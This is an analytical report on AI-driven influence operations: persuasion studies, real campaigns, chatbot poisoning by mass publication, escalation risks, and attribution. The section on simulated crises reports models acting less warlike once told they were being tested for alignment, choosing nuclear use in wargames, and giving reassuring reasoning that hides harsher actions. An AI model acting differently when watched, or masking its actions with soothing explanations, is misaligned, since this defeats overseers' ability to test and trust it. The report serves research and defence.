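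High output and wide reach do not by themselves show that an influence operation changed what people think or do. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that in 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 staff, who published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. That estimate includes people who may have scrolled past a single post.

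Automation mostly raises output. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. But more posts do not guarantee more readers. OpenAI (2025) found that the "Newstop Africa" operation had about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos, but only 172 followers on X, where no post had more than four retweets. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

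Follower counts can also mislead. OpenAI examined an X account with 17,000 followers that someone had created in 2014, used for three days and then left silent until 2024. Its operators had probably taken it over, along with followers who had never chosen to read their posts.

### What people believe after reading or talking

In an early test, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024) had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write articles making the same points as real propaganda from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns. Among more than 8,000 Americans, about 24% of those who read no article agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions. When a person edited the instructions or picked the best drafts, GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as the originals. Even this outdated model could do most of a propagandist's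 writing, at least for readers who finish the article.

Conversation adds to this effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The average effect was 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would produce 15.9. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, or roughly 10 points against 7.

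The study, published in *Science*, also tested several common fears about AI propaganda. Tailoring arguments to a person's views and background added less than half a point on average, which suggests that the psychological profiles GoLaxy advertises would add little. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked much better, but the claims became less reliable. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying did not seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one without that instruction.

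Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small open model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. An armed force could therefore build a fairly persuasive system without an AI company's permission.

*Nature* published a second large study at the same time, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). It randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Among about 2,300 Americans, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's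 candidate moved by about 10 points. A smaller effect would be expected in the American race, where most voters had already made up their minds. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which a covert operator would hide.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found shifts of 2.5 to 4 points and no clear advantage for interactive or personalised messages over a single generic one. The *Science* study, which favoured conversation, deserves more weight on that question because it was much larger. The two studies roughly agree on personalisation.

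### Speed, fading and action

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The models beat champion debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Their advantage came from volume. The models wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

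Automated replies on social media are usually short. A two-sentence reply to a stranger's comment loses most of the advantage the experiment measured, though the software still costs far less than a debater.

The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The earlier *Science* study had found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two studies suggest that a single conversation has a small but lasting effect, and that an operator who wants a larger one would have to talk to the same people again.

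How much a message changes people's opinions is also a poor guide to whether it gets them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign real petitions under their own names. In the second of two experiments, talking with an AI model about the petition raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points compared with talking about a neutral topic. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting people to sign.

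The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both experiments, but they compared only 15 and eight conditions, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not support the petition, and changed behaviour mostly among people who already did. An operation meant to bring a crowd onto the street may therefore be able to find people who already agree and give them a reason to act that day, without changing anyone's opinion.

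### Groups of agents

A single operator can now run many artificial participants in one discussion, and people may go along with what looks like a majority. Repetition could also persuade them. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* starts from the "illusory truth effect", the tendency to find a claim more believable after hearing it several times. Older campaigns pasted the same text across many accounts, which is easy to spot, but a language model can reword the claim for each account.

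There is still little direct evidence of how automated influence affects groups. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) put participants in a chat with three AI agents, which all opposed them, split two to one in their favour, or gradually changed sides. Participants recorded their opinions and confidence after each round, so the study measured the immediate effects of pressure, not lasting belief. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), 127 people from Chinese universities worked with varying numbers of agents towards shared descriptions of abstract shapes. The task did not involve political identity, and only six people took part in the condition where agents made up three quarters of the group. Neither experiment can show whether a large number of AI agents would change someone's view of a war.

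### When the persuader has to wait for an opening

The best test of ordinary use so far is a field experiment from November 2026. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After a month of normal use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, like those in the survey experiments.

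Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the open conversation changed support by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by about 1, a change the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. Being in that group raised the chance of hearing the intended argument at least once by only 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share estimates the effect on those who heard the argument because of the experiment:

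0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so rarity cannot explain the whole difference. The hidden arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People still noticed them, and they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it than the control group. In another experiment, reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the strongest warning about a model's bias lowered its rated persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations.

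A foreign military would usually start from a weaker position than Velez and colleagues, who controlled an assistant that people were paid to use every week. But the military could go where people are already arguing about politics instead of waiting for the subject to come up.

### What happened in real operations

*Generative propaganda* (2025) compared articles that DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, published before and after it began using a language model. With the model, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The model seems to have raised output without making the articles less persuasive, although the site may have changed in other ways at the same time. The survey readers were paid and were not the site's own audience,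 so the study provides little evidence about whether DCWeekly changed anyone's mind.

The best evidence on this question is older and comes from the 2016 US election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked the Twitter feeds of nearly 1,500 Americans to surveys taken during the election. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, and 1% of users accounted for 70% of it. Posts from American news media and politicians vastly outnumbered the Russian ones.

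The study is fairly strong evidence against a large effect from those tweets. It did not cover Facebook or the emails that Russian military intelligence allegedly stole, which American newspapers reported on at length. It could also have missed an effect on a small group, such as journalists who quoted the fake accounts.

AI companies' reports add newer cases but rarely measure opinion. OpenAI rates operations on the six-point Breakout Scale. The lowest rating is for material that stays within one community on one platform. Higher ratings require it to spread to mainstream media or prominent people, and the top rating is for operations that trigger a policy response or another concrete action, or include a call for violence. Most operations rate 1 or 2. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI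 rated an Iranian operation 4 and a Russian one 5, the first it had considered high-impact.

The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Many of the articles drew few comments or reactions. An operation can therefore receive a rating of 4 while persuading very few people, because an editor's decision to publish counts toward the rating even if hardly anyone reads the piece.

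The Russian operation, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", ran a supposed think tank in Latin America. During protests in Bolivia in May, it released a fake recording in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The government issued a denial, so the operation changed what officials did that day, whether or not any resident believed the recording.

AI was only part of this success. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the think tank's published work was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) had already found that the popularity of the accounts posting the material probably mattered more than the use of AI to make it.

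These reports are not a fair sample of all operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that it covers the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. AI companies also see only their own customers, so they miss operators who run open models on their own machines.

### Can mass publication influence chatbots?

The Pravda network of mass-publishing websites has few human readers for its size, and some researchers think it is aimed mainly at software. Its pages could reach a chatbot in two ways. A developer might collect them as training data for a future model, or a chatbot might find them when it searches the web to answer a question. The second route is faster, and it is easier to observe because chatbots often show their sources.

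Two audits from 2025 seem to contradict each other. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and found that about a third of the answers repeated them. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, whose study supplied the low figures in the Carnegie commentary, found that chatbots seldom linked to Pravda sites.

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard started with claims it knew the Pravda network had published. It worded some prompts as if the claim were true and, in others, asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it. This is a useful stress test, but it overstates what a typical user would see. A chatbot may also have picked up a claim from Russian state media, so a repeated claim does not prove the Pravda sites were responsible.

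Alyukov and colleagues found that the links tended to appear where reliable material on a subject was scarce, which researchers call a data void. A chatbot's search will probably find a reputable newspaper's article on a claim if one exists, but when only Pravda sites mention an obscure village or laboratory, the chatbot has little else to use. Mass publication is therefore most likely to work on narrow, new or invented stories. Armies produce many such stories because the first reports from a battlefield are often about places no journalist can reach.

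Neither audit shows how often real users ask such questions. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis that found that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, concerned elections or voting. The chatbots in both audits have also changed since 2025. A better test would be to ask current models about claims that appear only on Pravda sites, then repeat the questions with those sites removed from the search results.

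### From a survey to a feed or a war

Participants in an experiment are paid to listen to one side, and the researcher asks for their opinion minutes later. People on social media see dozens of competing messages and can easily scroll past them. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their study of expert persuaders that the number of people who see a piece of content varies far more than how strongly it persuades each of them.

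An operation's effect on average opinion depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves each of them. If an operation gets 2% of a city's residents to have a long conversation that moves each of them 10 points, the city's average opinion moves 0.2 points. A crude video that half the city sees, and that moves each viewer half a point, shifts the average by 0.25 points. If the effect of the conversations fades as it did in the follow-up study, about 0.03 of their 0.2 points will remain some months later.

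The experiments are even harder to apply to war, because no study here tested soldiers, people under bombardment, or residents of an occupied town. People who have lost relatives may reject anything they associate with the enemy, however many facts it contains, while people who are frightened and cut off from other news may believe a rumour they would normally check. The experiments do not show which reaction would be stronger.

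A small average effect can still have serious consequences. An average shift of one point could mean that everyone moved slightly or that one person in a hundred moved a great deal. If that person decides whether to open a bridge, the average is almost irrelevant. In a three-day crisis, it also hardly matters if the effect fades months later. But the few people who make such decisions are difficult to study, and none of these experiments shows that a chatbot or a fake account can influence them.

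### What could a command honestly measure?

A command can measure the effect of its own messages much better than the effect of an enemy's, because it controls who receives them. Suppose again that it wants drivers to keep off a convoy route. It chooses 20 similar villages, picks ten at random for a loudspeaker message, and counts cars for a week before and a week after the message.

| | Cars per day before | Cars per day after | Change |
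|---|---|---|---|
| Villages with the message | 400 | 300 | −100 |
| Villages without it | 400 | 340 | −60 |

Traffic fell by 100 cars a day where people heard the message, but it also fell by 60 where nobody heard it, perhaps because fuel had become expensive. A better estimate of the message's effect is therefore 40 fewer cars a day. With only 20 villages, that figure could be partly luck, so the staff should report a range. If the message is a safety warning, withholding it from ten villages would be wrong, and the command would have to compare traffic in the weeks before and after the message, which is weaker evidence.

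Opinion is harder to measure, because small effects need very large samples. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. An effect as large as that of the open conversation (*d* = 0.36) requires about 120 people in each group. The hidden campaign's effect (*d* = 0.034) requires about 13,600. Asking the same people before and after reduces the number considerably, which is how Velez and colleagues managed with fewer. A command that polls 1,000 residents after a campaign will probably see nothing, or mistake a random wobble for success.

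A command can rarely tell whether an enemy's campaign changed opinions, because it does not know who saw the messages or what those people would have thought without them. It can usually count posts, estimate reach and record concrete responses such as a denial, a protest or a delayed convoy. Without a comparison group, it should record the effect on opinion as unknown.

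## Could automated narrative operations escalate a crisis?

Automated narrative operations could make a crisis more dangerous, but there is no public evidence that such an operation has led a state to attack. Escalation means moving to more violent methods or widening a conflict, so a flood of posts counts as escalation only if it changes what a government or its armed forces do. In the best documented cases, false stories have produced an angry statement from a minister, a president's call to his generals and a lot of confusion.

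### Five ways it could happen

The most direct danger is a false alarm. A fabricated order, or a fabricated event such as an explosion at an air base, could reach a feed that warning officers or their software read. If a commander responds by putting forces on alert, the rival may respond in turn. A correction may come too late, because the rival is reacting to real troops. A fake event is probably easier to use than a fake order, since armed forces authenticate the orders that matter most. In September 2017, during a confrontation with North Korea, American military families in South Korea received fake phone alerts and Facebook messages telling them to evacuate. US Forces Korea quickly denied sending them. If many families had left, North Korea might have concluded that an American strike was coming.

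Public anger can also narrow a leader's choices. If a fake video of a massacre or a humiliating apology spreads, and broadcasters and politicians repeat it, even a leader who doubts the story finds it hard to do nothing. The Pakistani research institute CISS argues that a deepfake can matter in a crisis without convincing most people, as long as it spreads far enough to shape first reactions. Fake accounts seem to change few minds, but they can imitate anger, and a leader who judges the public mood by counting posts may feel pressured even when few real voters are angry.

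A government may instead read an influence campaign as preparation for an attack, especially if it already describes the other side's messages as aggression. It might then mobilise or strike first. The inference has some basis, because attackers do combine the two. On 28 February 2026, the day American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran, hackers used an Iranian prayer-calendar app with 5 million downloads to urge soldiers to lay down their arms. *“AI垃圾宣传时代”，美伊信息战如何过招* (Feng and Liu, 2026), an article for China's state-run *Global Times*, mentions the view that the United States and Israel were responsible for the hack.

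Campaigns without an attack are much more common, however. Suppose a rival attacks in one week out of 1,000, a surge of hostile posts comes before 90% of attacks, and similar surges occur in 10% of ordinary weeks. A surge then raises the chance of an attack from 0.1% to about 0.9%. That may justify a closer look at the rival's troops, but hardly a mobilisation. If automation made surges so easy to produce that they occurred in half of all ordinary weeks, the chance after a surge would be under 0.2%. Surges would then be a weaker warning sign, though a nervous staff might not recognise this.

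Two automated systems could trigger each other without anyone intending it. One side's monitoring software could flag the other's posts as hostile and set off a burst of replies, which the other side's software would flag in turn. No military is known to have connected its software this way, but SOCOM asked industry for the ability to reply in real time, which would supply half of the loop.

A government may also retaliate against a narrative operation by other means, such as sanctions, a cyberattack or an air strike, and the target may respond in turn. The *Washington Post* reported that US Cyber Command cut off the Internet Research Agency's internet access around the 2018 midterm elections. Russia is not known to have answered with force. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so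 the hacking did not start the violence.

### When each side answers the other's last move

A simple model shows when an exchange between two automated systems settles down and when it runs away. Each side publishes one unit of material whatever happens, plus a multiple of what the other side published in its last move. If *x* and *y* are the two sides' activity, and *a* and *b* are their multiples, then

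next *x* = 1 + *a* × last *y*

next *y* = 1 + *b* × last *x*

This is related to, but simpler than, the arms race model that the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson developed before the Second World War. In the table, both sides start at 1 and have the same multiple, so their activity is always equal.

| Move | Each side's activity, multiple of 0.5 | Each side's activity, multiple of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
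| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 9.93 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 32.15 |

With multiples of 0.5, both sides settle at 2, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With multiples of 1.2, each reply is larger than the move that provoked it, so activity grows without limit. In general, the exchange settles if *a* × *b* is less than 1. Side *x* then settles at (1 + *a*) / (1 − *ab*), and side *y* at (1 + *b*) / (1 − *ab*).

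The effect of a human pause depends on how the officer uses it. If an officer approves every reply after an hour, ten moves take ten hours instead of perhaps ten minutes. Activity still reaches 32, but leaders have time to notice and talk to each other. If the officer uses the pause to cut one side's multiple to 0.5 while the rival keeps 1.2, the product of the two multiples falls to 0.6 and the exchange settles, with the restrained side at 3.75 and the rival at 5.5. One side can therefore stop the escalation without the other's agreement if it accepts publishing less than its rival. Skipping a single reply and then returning to the old multiple only delays the growth.

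The model leaves out a lot. Budgets and platform limits would stop real activity from growing forever, and a real command wouldn't see every hostile post or answer at a fixed rate. The multiples 0.5 and 1.2 are only illustrations, because nobody has measured them for an actual pair of systems. Most importantly, the model counts only messages. A 32-fold increase in posts is not in itself a war, but such a spiral becomes dangerous if it sets off a false alarm, makes a leader fear public anger, or convinces someone that an attack is coming.

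### What changed in three cases

The clearest case of a false story leading to an official threat dates from December 2016, before generative AI was in wide use. A website called AWD News reported that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The man it quoted had already left the post. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel had forgotten that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the original threat was invented. The story changed what a minister said, but neither country is known to have moved any forces. The risk of escalation was also lower because the two countries were not in a crisis with each other at the time.

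India and Pakistan were in a very serious crisis in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April, and on 7 May India launched strikes inside Pakistan. A deepfake then appeared to show India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, apologising for the strikes. Sagar and Mahajan (2025), in *The Digital Frontier*, report that the video went viral and that the Indian government's fact-checkers quickly debunked it. Another fake appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft.

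The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025) found coordinated falsehoods on both sides, and Indian influencers who openly called their efforts "electronic warfare". But the most influential false reports may not have needed AI. Indian television announced victories that had not happened, including a naval attack on Karachi. Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* describes how Indian fact-checkers dealt with such claims from broadcasters, YouTubers and social media during the four days of fighting. South Asian Voices considers false news especially destabilising between India and Pakistan because they distrust each other deeply and their recent crises have escalated fast.

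This is a good reason to worry, but no public record shows that a fake changed a military decision on either side. *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025), a commentary in Modern Diplomacy, mentions fake audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. Neither government seems to have confirmed that the recording existed or that it affected anyone's plans. Pakistan sent a real nuclear signal on 10 May, when its military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. India had just struck Pakistani air bases, which explains the signal well enough without a fake recording.

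In March 2026 Donald Trump, who as president could order a nuclear strike, said that he had seen a video of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire and had called his generals to ask about it. According to Coast FM's *Trump fooled by fake AI video*, they told him it was fake. Cai (2026) reported for Reuters that Trump then accused Iran of using AI as a "disinformation weapon" and, without evidence, accused Western media of working with Iran. The video prompted the call and the accusations, but there is no sign that it changed an order.

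A phone call was enough because the ship was American. A leader who sees a video of an enemy missile leaving its shelter can't call the crew, and may have to decide how to respond before satellite images arrive.

Brookings examined notes that X users had added to disputed posts. More than 5,000 notes had mentioned AI since the start of the war, and the share that did so had grown from 1.5% around the 2024 US election to 7% or 8%. These figures probably overstate the amount of AI content, because users can be wrong and the search included broad terms such as "bot". Brookings suggests that Iran may have used fakes to weaken American support for the war until Trump gave up. If so, Iran was trying to end the fighting sooner, but a convincing fake of a burning aircraft carrier could just as easily have led to demands for revenge.

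Doubt about genuine material is dangerous too. X's chatbot, Grok, labelled videos of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as deepfakes and fed rumours about where he was. After Israel's first strikes on Iran in June 2025, fact-checkers at EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, found people dismissing authentic photographs as fake. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that generative AI lets every side in a war replace documented reality with permanent doubt. An officer who has seen 20 fake attacks may hesitate over a real one, or may disregard anything the enemy says about its intentions.

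Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads SOCOM, gave a similar warning in August 2026. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports his view that simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information and, as a result, America's ability to organise a joint response to an attack. He admitted that his own staff had made deepfakes that outsiders probably couldn't recognise. He also expected AI agents to attack the data commanders rely on, which could cause a false alarm much more directly than posting a video. The headline goes further than his quoted remarks, which do not include a case where deception widened a conflict.

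### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested whether language models escalate by asking them to advise or lead states in invented crises. The newest study suggests that these tests may be misleading. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. The average score fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added one sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values, and every model's score dropped.

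The added sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. If a command announces its safety test, the model may therefore be more warlike in use than it was in the test.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and repeated every version five times with the options in random order. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten nuclear force in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model, and to use it in under 2%. They were also inconsistent, with all five answers agreeing for only 43% of crisis prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The models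 chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real policies. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether experts would have been more consistent.

The language a model reasons in can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), models advised a nuclear-armed state whose opponent could not retaliate. When that state was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended one in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs, and all French and Portuguese runs. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs in every language. Touchent made launching the winning move and presented the crisis as an academic game, so the percentages are poor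 evidence of how often a real adviser would recommend a strike. But the differences between languages show that the results of a safety test in English may not hold in the other languages a multinational headquarters uses.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with teams of students given the same briefings and choices in four crisis exercises. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Both groups chose more severe actions as the crises continued. The models' explanations were mostly about cooperation and stability, even as their actions became harsher, so reassuring language in a model's advice is poor evidence that the advice is cautious.

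Models used nuclear weapons much more often in longer games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude Sonnet 4. None ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer, although they sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

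Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which the software replaced a leader's choice with a more severe one and told only that leader. This resembles a false alarm, because the opponent sees an attack and has to guess whether it was intentional. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had escalated an already extreme choice, while Gemini 3 Flash chose it deliberately once.

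The results vary too much with the set-up to give a probability of escalation. Nuclear use appeared in under 2% of answers in one benchmark, but in most matches of a game with a winner, a loser and a deadline. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) states that its main aim is not to show that models behave like human leaders or states. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive in some respects than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, but those models are now well out of date.

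None of these studies tested a model that was running an influence campaign, or placed one inside a working staff, where lawyers, intelligence officers and allies can object. A real staff might reject a reckless suggestion, or accept it through automation bias. If many headquarters use the same few models, they may also miss the same deception, a risk that *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls "algorithmic monoculture". The simulations are most useful for showing which faults to look for. A headquarters can run the same repeated, multilingual checks on an AI adviser as on its monitoring software. It can run them with and without a deadline, and without telling the adviser that it is being tested.

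### Could narrative operations restrain violence?

Some strategists think that operations below the threshold of armed conflict make war less likely because they give governments an alternative to force. Krewson and Clarke argue that accurate information can change an opponent's calculations before anyone dies, and that deterrence works by affecting what an opponent thinks. Even false claims of victory could help a leader stop fighting, since a public that believes its side has won may not demand another strike, but such claims could also make a compromise look like a betrayal. The four days of fighting in 2025 ended despite many false victory claims, but this doesn't show that the claims helped.

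Research on cyber operations gives some reason to doubt that automated narrative operations would escalate a crisis. States have attacked each other's networks for decades, but these attacks have rarely led to armed conflict. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that states seldom have a suitable cyber weapon ready for immediate retaliation, because they need time to gain access to an enemy's network and often can't be sure of the effect. In experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that American respondents were less likely to support retaliating with force after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with the same effects.

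Narrative operations are only partly comparable to cyberattacks. Posts usually do less damage, so the target has less reason to respond with force. But automated replies need no secret access and very little preparation, so they mostly avoid the delays of cyber retaliation. The peaceful record also comes largely from operations that people ran outside a nuclear crisis, and a rare failure during such a crisis could matter more than hundreds of harmless exchanges.

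Open disclosure seems more likely to calm a crisis. After Israel's correction in 2016, Pakistan's minister had nothing further to answer, and India's fact-checkers could debunk the Jaishankar video because its subject was their own foreign minister. Bradley called "early credible illumination" of hostile behaviour a critical advantage. Disclosure can correct a mistake but can't reverse a decision to attack, as the American warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine showed.

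A government that wants disclosure to work in a crisis needs a reputation for telling the truth and people who can check claims quickly. A hotline or another agreed channel would also help. Covert automated campaigns put the government's reputation at risk, because a state whose fake accounts have just been exposed will find it harder to persuade a frightened rival that a video of its missiles is false.

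## What happens when an operation is blamed on the wrong actor?

A government that blames the wrong actor for an influence operation may retaliate against a state that had nothing to do with it, while the real operator carries on. It may also dismiss its own citizens' complaints as foreign propaganda. Correcting the mistake gives the public a reason to doubt the next accusation, even if that one is true. Nobody knows how often this happens, because platforms and intelligence services usually keep the evidence secret.

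Attribution means judging who carried out or ordered an operation. In practice, it involves four judgements: which accounts belong together, who runs them, who pays for or orders the work, and whether a government will say so publicly. An investigator can get the first right and the others wrong.

### From a group of accounts to a public accusation

Investigators link accounts and websites by the details they have in common. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, looked for substitute websites after the European Union banned RT and Sputnik in 2022. Its analysts counted a site as part of RT's network only if it matched on at least two technical points, such as an internet address and a Google Analytics account. One match can easily be a coincidence. Small websites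 often share an internet address, and a Russian foundation's website that Smith and colleagues examined shared its address with about 1,700 others.

Investigators look at login records, email addresses, payments and working hours to find out who runs the accounts. Platforms hold most of this evidence. In September 2022 Meta traced a network of more than 60 imitation European news sites to Russia without naming an organisation. In December Meta (2022) named two Russian companies, Structura National Technologies and the Social Design Agency. The network had spent about $105,000 on advertising, mostly in US dollars and euros, so the currency alone would have pointed away from Russia.

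Evidence of who ordered the work is much harder to get. A platform can record an employee logging in, but not the meeting where a client chose the subject. Investigators need contracts, instructions, correspondence or an informant. Leaked documents and an American court filing later linked the Social Design Agency's work to the Kremlin's staff.

The last judgement, whether to name a culprit publicly, is political. Doing so may expose a secret source, invite a lawsuit or damage relations with another government. Palmertz (2025) argues in *Attribution of Information Influence Operations* that public attribution also helps institutions at home work from the same evidence and helps allies coordinate their response. These are good reasons to publish a sound finding, but they may also tempt officials to name someone before the evidence is strong enough.

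Outsiders can rarely check an attribution. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, reviewed 59 research reports and found that 19 made their own attribution, 26 repeated someone else's, and ten added evidence to an existing one. Most relied on a platform's conclusion without seeing the technical data behind it. Three reports that blame the same state may therefore contain only one independent finding.

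### When one state imitates another

Suppose investigators suspect two states. From past experience, they think state A runs 60% of operations like this one and state B runs 40%. They then find a trace, perhaps a distinctive way of registering websites, that appears in 90% of A's operations and 10% of B's.

Out of 100 such operations, A would run 60 and leave the trace in 54, while B would run 40 and leave it in 4. The trace would therefore appear in 58 operations, 54 of them (93%) run by A.

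Suppose B has learned to imitate A and leaves the trace in half of its operations. B then accounts for 20 of the operations with the trace, and the probability that A is responsible for one of them falls to 54 out of 74, or 73%. Investigators who blamed A whenever they found the trace would be wrong about one time in four, compared with one in 14 before.

| How often B's operations show the trace | Probability that A is responsible |
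|---|---|
| 10% | 93% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 60% |

In the last row, the trace is worthless, because it leaves the investigators with the 60% they started from.

A second trace helps if B cannot easily fake it. If a payment record also appears in 90% of A's operations and 10% of B's, and has no connection to the first trace, the probability that A ran the operation rises from 73% to 96%. But if B copies both traces together, the second adds nothing.

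The calculation also assumes that the list of suspects is complete. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the culprit is someone the investigators have not considered, such as a domestic campaign group, and that this actor's operations show the trace half the time. If A and B split the remaining 80% in the same ratio as before, the probability that A is responsible falls from 73% to 62%.

Real investigators must estimate these percentages from earlier cases. If they attributed those cases to A because of the same trace, they will find it in most of A's supposed operations, and one early misattribution can make all the later ones look well supported.

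### What AI changes

Investigators could once use awkward grammar to help guess an operator's native language. Language models have made this clue much weaker, since a Russian or Chinese operator can now write fluent German. The operator could also ask a model to include mistakes that a speaker of another language would make.

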